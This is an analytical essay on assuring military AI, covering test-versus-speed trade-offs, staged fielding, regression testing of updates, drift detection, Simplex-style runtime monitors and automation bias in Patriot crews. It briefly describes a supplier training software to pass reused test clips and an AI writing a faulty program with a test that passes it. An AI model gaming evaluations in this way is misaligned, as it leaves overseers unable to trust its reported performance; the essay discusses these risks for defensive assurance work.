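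In this example, autonomy took away the analyst's chance to catch a mistake, and the connection to a second drone turned a wrong label into a wrong action. The directive requires teams to assess the effects on people at every level of autonomy and to consider failures that spread between connected systems. Wider use also brings conditions that testers have not examined. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* notes that exhaustive testing is infeasible when a system's behaviour varies with its inputs and surroundings.

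Greater capability should also raise the rating, though this is less obvious because a better model makes fewer mistakes. People tend to check a tool less when it is usually right, and they give it harder tasks, whose answers are harder to check. A more capable agent can also do more damage if it strays from its task.

Teams must repeat the assessment when a material change in scope or output suggests a different level of risk. A supplier's update can make a model much more capable without changing its stated purpose, so a team may not notice that a new assessment is due. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) finds a similar gap in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which doesn't define which model updates are substantial enough to require new validation. A team can avoid arguing about what is substantial by listing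 in advance the changes that require a new assessment, such as a new tool, a new group of users or a new version of the model.

Developers of frontier models use a trigger of this sort, called a capability threshold. It is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards whatever its intended use. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels. A model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm is at the "High" level and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that could create unprecedented new routes to severe harm is at the "Critical" level and also needs safeguards during development.

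Capability thresholds cover risks that an army can miss when it rates each use of a model separately. A team rating a fuel-planning assistant will ask what happens if it miscounts the fuel, but has no obvious reason to ask whether the same model can break into computers. That ability matters once the assistant has network access. When a model crosses a threshold, the army should therefore rate every use of it again. It may still want the model, especially if it needs the ability for cyber operations, but with stronger controls.

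A model below every threshold may still be unfit for a particular military use, so the army still needs its own assurance case. Developers also decide whether their own models have crossed the thresholds, which gives the army reason to ask for the test results as well as the developer's conclusion.

### The case for speed

Ukraine provides the strongest argument for fielding early. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the peace research institute SIPRI, describes how Ukraine has used cheap drones to make up for shortages of tanks and artillery. Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukraine has used drones that can carry out part of an attack on their own. An army in that position loses soldiers while it waits for a useful drone to be approved. Its opponent also adapts, and an advantage from AI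 can disappear within months. By the time a drone passes a long test, it may no longer work against the enemy's defences.

The leaders of the UK Ministry of Defence drew the same lesson in their June 2026 letter, warning that Britain would lose its operational advantage unless it adopted AI faster than its adversaries. They set up a taskforce to speed up four kinds of work: combining intelligence, understanding radio and radar signals, planning, and controlling swarms of drones. A planning tool whose draft an officer can reject carries much less risk than a drone swarm, so a single pace for all four would be too slow for some or too fast for others.

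Delay also slows learning. Soldiers who use an early version find needs and faults that its designers missed, so the next version improves sooner. The letter promises AI in every major exercise, with a structured way to record the lessons. Exercises can provide much of this learning without exposing troops in combat to an unproven tool, though they can't reproduce a real opponent.

The urgency deserves some scepticism. Goussac and Boulanin caution that a lack of precise information makes it hard to judge how much AI has affected recent wars, and observe that companies selling AI have amplified governments' sense of urgency. Much of the delay is also unrelated to testing. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), the UK Ministry of Defence used to take an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million. Adding a three-month test would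 have lengthened that process by less than 4%.

In April 2026 the ministry opened a three-month route for buying software and AI. A three-month test would double the time that route takes, so the pressure to cut the test will grow as buying gets faster. Well-organised assurance can relieve some of this pressure. Kapusta and colleagues expect most of the acceleration under their framework to come from clear and consistent requirements, and Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) argue in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that effective assurance allows organisations to adopt AI rapidly.

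### The case for testing first

A system that fails early can kill people, as nearly happened when a support boat capsized off California. It can also escalate a conflict. If an autonomous boat rams a rival navy's patrol vessel in peacetime, repairing the software won't undo the crisis. And it can destroy trust in other systems. After a fatal accident, commanders may stop using every boat with similar software, including sound ones, and sailors who have seen too many false alarms may ignore a correct one. The navy would then lose some of the benefit it hoped to gain by moving quickly.

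Fielding a system early helps an army learn only if someone notices the failures, and some faults persist because nobody recognises them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes how a system's behaviour can drift after deployment, staff can rely on it too heavily, and institutions can discourage people from challenging its output. CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use.

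Procurement agencies therefore face what Goussac and Boulanin call a dilemma. They can wait until a system meets the established standards, or they can revise the standards to suit military AI. The better choice depends on how large the benefit and the harm would be and how long a fault would go unnoticed.

### An illustrative model

These quantities fit into a simple model. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real programme.

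An army can field a system now or test it for T months first. The system has a serious fault with probability q, and the test finds such a fault with probability d. Each month in the field, a sound system brings a benefit B, while a faulty one does harm H until someone notices the fault and withdraws the system, m months after fielding.

Testing loses T months of benefit, but only if the system was sound, so its expected cost is T(1 − q)B. It prevents harm only if a fault exists and the test finds it, so its expected saving is q·d·H·m. Testing first pays when

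q·d·H·m > T(1 − q)B.

Suppose the test takes three months, q is 0.2, d is 0.8, B is 10 and H is 30. Testing first loses 3 × 0.8 × 10, or 24 units of benefit. It saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 30, or 4.8 units, for each month that the fault would have gone unnoticed. Testing first is therefore better if m is more than 5 months.

For a single irreversible harm, such as sinking a ferry, the size of that harm replaces H·m. Testing first is worthwhile if the harm is greater than 24 / 0.16, or 150 units, which equals 15 months of benefit.

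| Change to the example | Testing first pays if a fault would go unnoticed for more than | Or if a single harm is more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 150 |
| Fault half as likely (q = 0.1) | 11 months | 338 |
| Test half as good at finding faults (d = 0.4) | 10 months | 300 |
| Test takes one month (T = 1) | 1.7 months | 50 |
| Benefit three times as large, as in a war (B = 30) | 15 months | 450 |

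How long a fault goes unnoticed matters as much as how much harm it does each month. Users will notice on the first day if a map tool puts roads in the wrong place, so a short test may be enough. A personnel tool that is slightly unfair to one group of officers does less harm each month, but it could run for years before anyone compares the results, and only a deliberate check is likely to reveal the fault.

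The army can also use the model to decide when to stop testing. Suppose one month of testing would find 60% of serious faults and three months would find 80%. The extra two months lose 16 units and save 1.2 units for each month that a fault would go unnoticed, so they are worthwhile only if that period, m, is more than about 13 months. For a single irreversible harm, they are worthwhile only if the harm exceeds 400 units. If m is 8 months, the army should test for one month and then field the system. If the system could sink a ferry, a harm of 1,000 units, the army should complete all three months.

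### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that sound systems always pass the test. If a quarter of them failed by bad luck and spent another three months in needless repairs, the expected loss from testing first would rise by 0.8 × 0.25 × 3 × 10, or 6 units. Testing first would then be worthwhile only if m were more than 6.25 months. A badly designed test can therefore lead an army to field a system too late even when it was right to test.

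An opponent can change several of the numbers. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) points out that adversaries can undermine assurance that rests on testing alone. The value of d is therefore lower for the weaknesses an enemy would look for. H may rise suddenly once the enemy discovers a weakness. B also depends on the opponent, since a tool that only matches the enemy's may still prevent a defeat.

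Nobody knows q precisely either. If reasonable estimates range from 0.1 to 0.4, the break-even time falls from 11 months at the lowest estimate to just under 2 at the highest. Considering only recoverable harm, an army that expects to notice a fault within a month can field the system whichever estimate is right. If it expects to take six months, the decision depends on q, and a short trial to estimate q would be more useful than further argument.

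Putting benefit and harm in the same units also hides who receives them. The vehicle finder protects the army's own soldiers, while a false detection may endanger a farmer and his family. Legal duties can't be traded against benefit, because a weapon that fails its legal review stays unlawful however large B is. The model also leaves out what is learned from early use and the trust lost after an early failure.

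Its most important simplification is that the army must field the system everywhere or not at all. Suppose instead that one brigade uses the system during the three-month test, and that this gives 30% of the full benefit and at most 10% of the full harm. The expected gain is 0.3 × 24, or 7.2 units. Even if nobody notices a fault during those months, the expected harm is at most 0.2 × 3 × 3, or 1.8 units, so limited use is better than waiting.

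### Staged fielding

In staged fielding, an army starts with a narrow use, states what evidence would justify a wider one, and decides beforehand what would make it withdraw the system. The British directive already contains some parts of this approach. It requires teams to limit the system's behaviour, which may mean restricting where or when it works, or what it does.

The ACT Government's *ACT AI Assurance Framework*, written for the civil service in Canberra, applies the same idea to questions that only a pilot project can answer. Under the framework, agencies treat these questions as medium risks, start with a pilot and monitor it closely for harm. That is sensible for most office software, but an open question about whether a weapon could cause irreversible harm should count as a high risk until someone has answered it.

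A plan for the vehicle finder might look like this.

| Permitted use | Evidence for going further | When to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| One brigade, on farmland in daylight, with at least three kilometres' visibility. Analysts also watch all the raw video. | At most 34 misses on 300 flights, with one lorry per flight | Ten or more misses in any batch of 50 lorries |
| All brigades, in the same conditions. Analysts check every box and a sample of the other footage. | Trials that show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 box in 20 is false | The same limit on misses, or signs that analysts have stopped checking |
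| Boxes may redirect a second drone without an analyst's approval. They may not start a strike. | A new risk rating for any wider use | The second drone leaves its permitted area even once |

The limit of 34 misses comes from the army's requirement. Software with a true miss rate of 15 lorries in 100 would stay within that limit less than 5% of the time. The withdrawal rule has to catch real problems and also avoid false alarms. If the software misses 8 lorries in 100, as it did in clear weather, about one batch in 180 will contain ten or more misses. If a new disguise raises the rate to 30 in 100, about 96% of batches will contain that many.

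The larger the batch, the longer a fault can go unnoticed. A brigade that sees ten lorries a week needs five weeks to complete a batch of 50. Smaller batches give earlier warning but lead to more false alarms or missed problems. The next section covers faster ways to detect a change.

The directive requires teams to halt an AI system safely when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, and to take it out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. An army can do this only if it can still do the work without the system. If it has moved half its analysts to other jobs because the software saved time, too few are left to watch the raw video, and a commander may keep a faulty system because having none would be worse. The plan should therefore keep enough trained analysts to do the work until the software has proved reliable enough for wider use.

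Limiting a weapon to a few units doesn't reduce every harm. A missile that strikes the wrong vehicle kills the people inside whether one brigade has the missile or twenty do. Because a strike can't be undone, the army should first field such a weapon's targeting software with no ability to fire. The software can select targets during exercises and patrols while a person records whether each choice was right. This provides evidence about recognition, but the army still needs a test range to check the strike itself.

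Limits also tend to erode. A brigade under attack in fog will be tempted to switch on a tool meant only for clear days, and the commander may be right if the alternative is no warning at all. The army can prepare by making the software show a warning or refuse to run in low visibility, and by naming the officer who may override it. It should also record each override, because frequent overrides suggest that the limit is too strict or that the unit has no workable alternative.

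Staged fielding can also become an excuse for delay, since a pilot with no end date may keep a good tool in one brigade for years. Fixing the fielding date in advance risks fielding a tool too soon, which is a weakness of the American aim of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. An army can instead set a date for each decision on whether to widen use, without committing to the outcome. On that date, if the evidence meets the stated standard, the risk owner widens the use or explains in writing why not. If the evidence falls short, the limits stay and the risk owner says what is missing and who will collect it.

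## How can a system stay assured when it keeps changing?

The supplier may already be offering a newer version of the vehicle finder by the date set for widening its use. The evidence from the 300 flights that supports the current version does not automatically apply to its replacement, and repeating every trial for each release would keep the army permanently behind the latest version. The team can update quickly only if it can work out which evidence an update has invalidated and renew only that evidence.

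### One update, from release to use

Suppose the supplier releases version 2 of the software, retrained on extra footage of snow and fog and with added labels for the type of vehicle.

The team starts by recording exactly what changed, whether in the file of learned numbers, the training data, the code that prepares the video, the laptop's software, or the confidence level above which the program draws a box. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, shows whether the version in the field is the one that the team tested, but not what effect a change will have.

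The team then goes back through the assurance case.

| Existing evidence | Does it hold for version 2? |
|---|---|
| Analysts alone missed 20 lorries in 100 | Yes, because it concerns people and not the software |
| 24 misses on 300 clear flights | No, but the team can reuse the footage if the supplier did not train on it |
| 25 misses when the team reran those flights on a laptop | No, because compression may affect the new version differently |
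| 18 misses on 60 flights in dense fog | Perhaps not, so the team needs new flights |
| Netting hid 27 lorries out of 30 | Assume so until a test shows otherwise |

Favourable results lapse with the old version, while known weaknesses stay on the list until someone disproves them.

The team next runs a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to find out whether something that worked has broken. On the 300 clear flights, version 2 misses 20 lorries, four fewer than version 1. It finds 16 that version 1 missed, but misses 12 that version 1 found. Of the 20 white lorries in the footage, version 1 missed one and version 2 misses eight. A likely reason is that white patches in the winter footage were nearly always snow. The team noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, so it could be a coincidence. To check, the team makes 60 more flights over white lorries, and version 2 misses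 21 of the lorries. Although version 2 misses fewer lorries overall, an opponent can now make a lorry harder to detect by painting it white.

Comparing each version only with the previous one is also risky. If the army accepts any version that is at most five percentage points worse than the one before, the miss rate could rise from 8 in 100 to 12 and then 16, over the army's limit of 15. Each version therefore has to meet the original limit as well.

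Test footage also becomes less useful with reuse. If the supplier learns which clips its software failed on, it can train the next version to pass them without improving it elsewhere, so the team has to keep some footage secret and replace it regularly. Testing many releases also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If each of ten releases is exactly at the limit and has a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes.

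New abilities need their own tests. Version 2 misses nine lorries on 120 new flights in dense fog, which is evidence that its miss rate in those conditions is below about 13 in 100. Nobody has written a requirement for the vehicle-type labels, so the team switches them off.

A new language model may have abilities that its buyer didn't ask for. An army can draw on other organisations' evaluations to look for them. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, some of them unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what a model can do. An army could learn from the results that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

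The risk owner approves version 2 for foggy days in one brigade, and version 1 stays in use on clear days. Without version 2, the analysts would have only raw video on foggy days. They will keep watching that video, and they know about the white lorries. For the first two weeks, version 2 runs in shadow mode, processing live video without showing analysts its boxes.

Releasing an update to a small share of users first limits the harm from a flaw, but it also makes the flaw harder to detect. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. If each user asked one question a day, and an update raised wrong answers from 20 in 1,000 to 21, a full release would add 1,700 wrong answers a day. A release to 1% of users would add only 17, but that group would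 already get about 340 wrong answers a day, and chance alone typically varies that total by 18. Even if someone checked every answer, it would take about ten days to see the increase clearly.

### Noticing that performance has slipped

Refusing all updates doesn't keep a system assured, because a system can also get worse when nobody updates it. Engineers call this drift. It happens when conditions move away from those in which the system learned and passed its tests, for example when snow falls, a unit fits a new camera, or the enemy starts hiding its lorries.

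A running score, which statisticians call a cumulative sum chart, detects a rise in the miss rate sooner than the previous section's rule of withdrawing the software after ten misses in a batch of 50 lorries. The team adds five points for each lorry the software misses and subtracts one for each it finds, never letting the score go below zero, and suspends the software when the score reaches 26. At the normal miss rate of 8 in 100, this gives a false alarm about once in 9,000 lorries, the same as the batch rule. If the miss rate rises to 30 in 100, the score reaches 26 after about 30 lorries, or about three weeks for a brigade that sees ten a week. If netting raises the rate to 90 in 100, six or seven lorries are usually enough.

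The score depends on someone finding the misses, so analysts have to keep watching some footage in which the software found nothing. Many monitoring tools avoid this work by tracking inputs and outputs instead, such as the brightness of the video or the number of boxes per hour. These measures would detect a snowfall but are poor at detecting netting, because a road full of hidden lorries produces as few boxes as an empty one.

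When a score reaches its limit, the team needs an old version to go back to, one that is still installed, compatible with current equipment and approved for use. In its guide *Testing and Evaluation*, the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, asks organisations whether they have clear indicators for retiring a system. Going back fixes a fault that the update introduced, but if the enemy's new netting caused the misses, version 1 will do no better, and the analysts have to return to raw video.

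### Permission that covers the next version

American forces need an authority to operate, a formal permission based on a security review, before they run software on a military network. Traditionally, an official reviews and approves one version of the software. Courtney (2026), a naval officer writing for programme managers, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that this usually takes three to six months or longer in all three services he examined. That is too slow to meet the American aim of fielding new models within 30 days. In the Army, approval for the main office network does not cover devices in the field, which need a separate assessment.

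Under a continuous authority to operate, the official approves the process that produces and monitors the software. Every change goes through the same automated tests and security scans, and the official can see the results. A version that passes can be released without a new application.

This suits ordinary security faults, for which automatic scanners exist. It is less reassuring for AI, because a secure model can still give wrong answers. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that a version of ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's approved tools for unclassified work in August after months of security testing. Such testing checks whether data could leak or an intruder could get in. A unit that wants to use the model for supply planning still has to find out how often it gets bridge limits wrong. Likewise, version 2 of the vehicle finder would pass every security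 scan, and it would also pass every performance check if the pipeline checked only the average.

Evidence from one military service is also hard to reuse in another. Courtney imagines the US Navy adapting an Air Force program that predicts faults in aircraft engines for use on ship turbines. Because no joint standard defines sufficient evidence, the Navy's testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's assurance case. Some retesting is right, since ships are a new operating domain. But the testers could sort the existing results, as the team did for version 2, to separate those that depend on aircraft from those that don't.

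### Changes that nobody announces

All this assumes the army knows about the update. A model that runs on the supplier's computers can change overnight, and so can its system prompt, the standing instructions that the supplier places ahead of each user's message. In July 2025 xAI's model Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, attributed this to an updated system prompt. The episode involved the public chatbot, but it shows how much a few lines of text can change a model's behaviour.

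An unannounced change to a system invalidates earlier evidence even when the new version is better, because nobody can tell which version the test results apply to. The risk owner accepted the residual risk of a version that has since been replaced.

The surest protection against a supplier's changes to a model is for the army to run its own copy, or for the supplier to keep a numbered version available until the army has tested the next. Otherwise, the army can put the same 300 questions to the model each morning and compare the answers. A change that affects 2% of all answers has less than a 1% chance of affecting none of the 300, but a change that affects one answer in 1,000 has a 74% chance. A language model's wording also varies from day to day, so the army has to learn what variation is normal before it can recognise a change.

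The Pentagon has begun to ask AI suppliers for more information. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes guidance from autumn 2026 under which buyers may demand system documentation and details of a model's evaluations and safeguards. Suppliers get 15 business days to answer a written complaint about an output. But the guidance is meant to enforce an order on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and a complaint comes only after something has gone wrong. For assurance, it would be more useful for contracts to require notice before any change to the model or its instructions.

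### The evaluation system sought in March 2026

Repeating this work by hand for every model and supplier would be slow. On 11 March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, asked companies for a shared system to do it, under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes the request for a harness, which is software that feeds tasks to a model, records what it does and scores the results. The harness was to work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection.

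The central idea is a standard interface. According to the defence journalist Peck, any contractor's model should fit into the same architecture, with no systemic advantage to particular suppliers. When a new model comes out, the test harness would load and test it automatically, so an army could compare it with the current model on the same tasks.

Those tasks would come from missions. Suppliers had to propose how to identify the abilities a mission needs, break them into measurable tasks, and define a good score. ExecutiveGov adds that the benchmarks had to resist gaming, change as models change, and use openly available models to set fair baselines.

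The agencies also wanted to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Suppose analysts alone find 80 of 100 lorries, the software alone finds 92, and analysts using the software find 88 because they reject some of its correct detections. Testing only the software would overstate what the brigade gains, and comparing analysts with and without it would not show that they find four fewer lorries than the software does alone.

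To cover war conditions, the harness also had to simulate degraded networks in a repeatable way, since a model that works on sharp video may fail on the blurred frames that get through a jammed link. It had to run automated adversarial tests as well, such as feeding the model hostile prompts. Automation makes it easy to repeat known attacks after each update, but people still have to invent new ones.

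Companies had 13 days to respond. By early December 2026 neither office seems to have announced a winner or published a result, so the request is evidence only of what the agencies thought they lacked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* had already identified much the same lack of standard, enforceable benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. A harness would speed up testing of each new model, but it would not have found the white lorries unless someone had recorded colour.

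The Pentagon has bought smaller pieces. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Army awarded about $6.3 million for software to identify "unpredictable" AI behaviour, with the research organisation Battelle doing the work. The US Navy's Project AMMO, which updates the models on underwater drones, has a measured result. Edwards reports that its tools cut the time needed for an update by 97% in an exercise in autumn 2023. At that rate, an update that had taken six months would take about five days. The Navy followed up with a $16.5 million deal, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). The 97% figure measures how quickly a new model reached the drones, and a navy would also want to know whether the new model detected more.

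### When AI writes the software

AI now also writes changes to ordinary military software, including the programs around a model. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, treats code written by AI as "unverified input". It holds developers fully accountable for that code and requires the same or similar review and security testing as for code written by people. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security.

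The instruction applies the review to automated tests as well as code, because a model that misreads a requirement may write a faulty program and then a test that the program passes. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software. If a model is later found to leave out a safety check regularly, teams can use these records to find the programs it wrote.

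Under the Pentagon's procedures for AI-assisted software development, the organisation responsible for each military capability that uses AI must define measurable benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. The procedures also promote continuous authorisation, direct officials to accept shared evidence instead of repeating assessments, and require ways to roll software back. Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that they came amid wider concern about the pace of AI development.

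These rules are sound, and most of them restate good engineering practice. The instruction lets each organisation decide what counts as a satisfactory benchmark and allows exceptions on request. It doesn't cover early research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use. Human review is likely to be the bottleneck. If AI tools let a team change 30,000 lines of critical code a week, and a careful reader can check 300 lines an hour, the reading alone takes 100 hours. Unless the team hires more reviewers or changes less code, it will have to read less carefully, and its records won't show that it did.

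### A simple controller behind a complex one

Another approach is to design the system so that its safety depends less on the part that changes. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed one such design, Simplex, in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, serves as a backup that can bring it to safety. When the backup is needed, a run-time monitor switches control to it while there is still time to recover.

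A drone boat moving at 15 metres per second that can slow by 1.5 metres per second every second needs 15² / (2 × 1.5), or 75 metres, to stop. If detecting a danger and reacting to it take two seconds, the boat travels another 30 metres before it starts to slow. The monitor must therefore act when a fixed obstacle is 105 metres ahead, plus a margin for radar error. Another vessel approaching at 10 metres per second would cover 120 metres in the 12 seconds the boat takes to react and stop, which raises the distance to 225 metres.

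The calculation doesn't depend on how the autonomy software works, so a supplier can replace that software every week without invalidating the evidence about the monitor, as long as the radar, the brakes and the assumed speed of other vessels stay the same. Worse software will trigger the monitor more often, which may make the boat less useful. Stopping also has to be safe, and it wasn't in May 2025, when the boats that idled together became a hazard.

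The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software, is the best-known military example of such protection. Its computers limit what experimental software may do, and control returns to the ordinary flight system and a safety pilot when the aircraft passes set limits. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, with more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The flights led up to mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. According to DARPA, the two pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights.

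These flights are weak evidence of reliability. Twenty-one flights without an accident would support only a claim of fewer than about 13 accidents in 100 flights, and the software changed from one flight to the next, which weakens even that claim. The flights do show that a team can change such software quickly and still fly it, with tested limits and trained pilots as backup. Missiles and cheap drones have no room for a safety pilot, so they would lack part of that backup.

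This design suits flight limits because instruments can measure height, speed and acceleration, engineers can calculate which combinations allow a recovery, and a safe action is usually available. These conditions are not met when a model assesses an enemy commander's intentions. No instrument measures how wrong the assessment is, and a checker that could recognise every error would have to be about as capable as the model itself. Refusing to answer is a possible safe action, but a headquarters under attack may need an answer.

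Monitors can still restrict what an agent does with its conclusions. If an agent plans a supply route, a simple program can compare each lorry's weight with the engineers' table of bridge limits, and block any order that sends a vehicle outside the permitted area. These checks catch an invented load limit, but they cannot catch a plan that stays within every limit and sends the convoy into an ambush.

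### What Ukraine's drones can teach

Ukraine has gone furthest in learning through use. Drone crews talk directly to the workshops that supply them, and makers change radio frequencies, software and guidance as Russian jamming changes. They keep adapting because an advantage can vanish within months, as Goussac and Boulanin found.

Estimates of the benefit of autonomous navigation are large but imprecise. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that it raised the share of drones that successfully engaged a target from between 10 and 20% to between 70 and 80%. In the same year Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's pilot-guided attack drones failed to reach their targets, so 20 to 40% arrived. These estimates come largely from interviews and measure different things. The improvement Bondar reported is large enough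 that part of it is probably real, but nobody has published a controlled comparison.

The records also over-represent successes. Ukraine rewards units with points for strikes confirmed on video, and a drone that loses its signal on the way may leave no useful video. Suppose a unit launches 200 drones, 120 disappear, and 56 of the other 80 hit something. The unit can truthfully report that 70% of its recorded attacks succeeded, although only 28% of its launches did. If an update makes more drones disappear early, the recorded success rate may stay the same, or even rise if the lost drones were on the hardest missions.

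Makers are filtered in a similar way. Suppose 32 workshops make monthly changes that have no effect, so each has an even chance of looking better than the month before. After five months, one workshop on average will have seemed to improve five times in a row, and visitors will want to know how it did so. Workshops whose changes failed lose their customers, and what they learned is often lost too.

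An army can correct much of this without slowing down by handing out old and new versions at random on the same day and the same stretch of front, and counting every launch. To detect an improvement from 20 hits in 100 launches to 30, it needs about 290 launches of each version, which a force that uses drones on Ukraine's scale can make quickly. But if the new version attacked friendly troops once in 1,000 launches, there would be a 75% chance of seeing no such case in those 290, so the army has to look for rare harms like this on a test range before it issues the update.

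## How far can human supervision make up for gaps in testing?

An army that needs a new drone now may want to field it before testing it on a range, with a person approving each target the software proposes. This supervision makes up for weaker evidence about the software only to the extent that the person catches its mistakes. The army can measure how often the person does so, but it may be tempted to assume the answer instead of testing it.

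### How much testing a reviewer can replace

Suppose the vehicle finder draws 1,000 boxes, ten of them false. If an analyst checks every box and catches half of the false ones, five remain, so the error rate falls only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200.

The catch rate determines how much testing analysts can replace. To show that fewer than 1 box in 1,000 is false, the zero-failure rule requires 2,995 clean trials of the software on its own. If analysts catch half of the errors, the software only needs an error rate below 1 in 500, which takes 1,497 trials to show. If they catch nine in ten, it only needs a rate below 1 in 100, which takes 299 trials. Analysts that good could cut the army's testing by nine-tenths. But if the army assumes that they catch nine in ten and they really catch half, it could accept five times as many false boxes as it meant to allow.

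Review also removes correct outputs. If analysts wrongly reject 2% of the 990 correct boxes, they lose about 20 real detections while removing five false ones. And checking boxes doesn't find the lorries that the software failed to mark.

Reviewers are less likely to catch errors that look plausible. Suppose a planning assistant makes 100 errors over several months. Eighty are obvious, such as a convoy routed across a lake, and 20 are plausible, such as a bridge's weight limit set ten tonnes too high. Staff officers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the plausible ones, so 24 get through. A better model makes only ten obvious errors but the same 20 plausible ones. Total errors fall by 70%, but the number that get through falls by less than a third, to 17. The officers' catch rate has fallen from 76% to 43%, although they are working just as carefully.

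Language models make this problem worse. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators may defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets.

### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to look, the skill to recognise an error, and some information that did not come from the machine. An analyst who sees only the label "lorry" and a grid reference can check whether the reference lies on a road, but not whether a lorry is there.

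The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, and an organisation that will take a refusal seriously. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives a civilian example of what can happen without these. The British Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system over the people who ran its branches, and 736 of them were wrongfully prosecuted.

Finally, the reviewer's errors have to differ from the machine's, just as rain that makes a drone boat's software fail should not also make its monitor fail. An analyst who sees only the blurred picture that misled the software is likely to make the same mistake.

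### The Patriot losses of 2003

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence missile lacked most of these things during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot's computer uses radar and other signals to classify approaching aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, examined what went wrong. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. American units made 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign. Nine were successful against ballistic missiles, and two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The sample is small, and a rate of two in 11 engagements does not measure the risk to each friendly flight, but the Army considered that rate unacceptable.

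In the first loss, the Patriot system mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, and a person confirmed the wrong target.

According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders then added a second human check. They kept the launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone returned them to ready. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18. The safeguard failed because the officer either did not know or did not remember that his order would let the system fire.

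Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets. The Army assumed that crews would compensate, but Hawley found that nobody had tested whether they could. Their training did not cover the fault, and official inquiries criticised it as "rote drills". Crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies.

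The problem was hard to fix. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software and a new command post designed to give officers a better picture of the air battle. Friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent" in that test, but the request to release the software mostly left out the crews' difficulties.

### Training or design?

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself. If most of the danger instead comes from how people use a system, better training for users should help a great deal.

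*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces such accidents to much earlier decisions, when contractors design software with little input from the people who will operate it. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. A timing error made the battery's computer less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long periods without restarting it. Even a more alert crew would have had little chance of noticing the error.

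ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy paper, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service, and calls for certification before the contract. The claim is too strong about training, which an army can change at any time, but it fairly describes the time and information available to the crew. Training cannot give them more time than the missile's flight allows, or show them data that the display leaves out. An army should therefore test supervision on a prototype, while the supplier can still change the display.

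### Aegis and the opposite mistake

The US Navy's Aegis air defence system has automatic modes much like Patriot's, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita show that the Navy used them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each radar track, and warned them in a 1991 training manual that the equipment for telling friend from foe could malfunction. The contrast suggests that rules, staffing and training can change how much people rely on similar machines. It is not a controlled comparison, because ships and missile batteries do different jobs and there are few accidents to compare.

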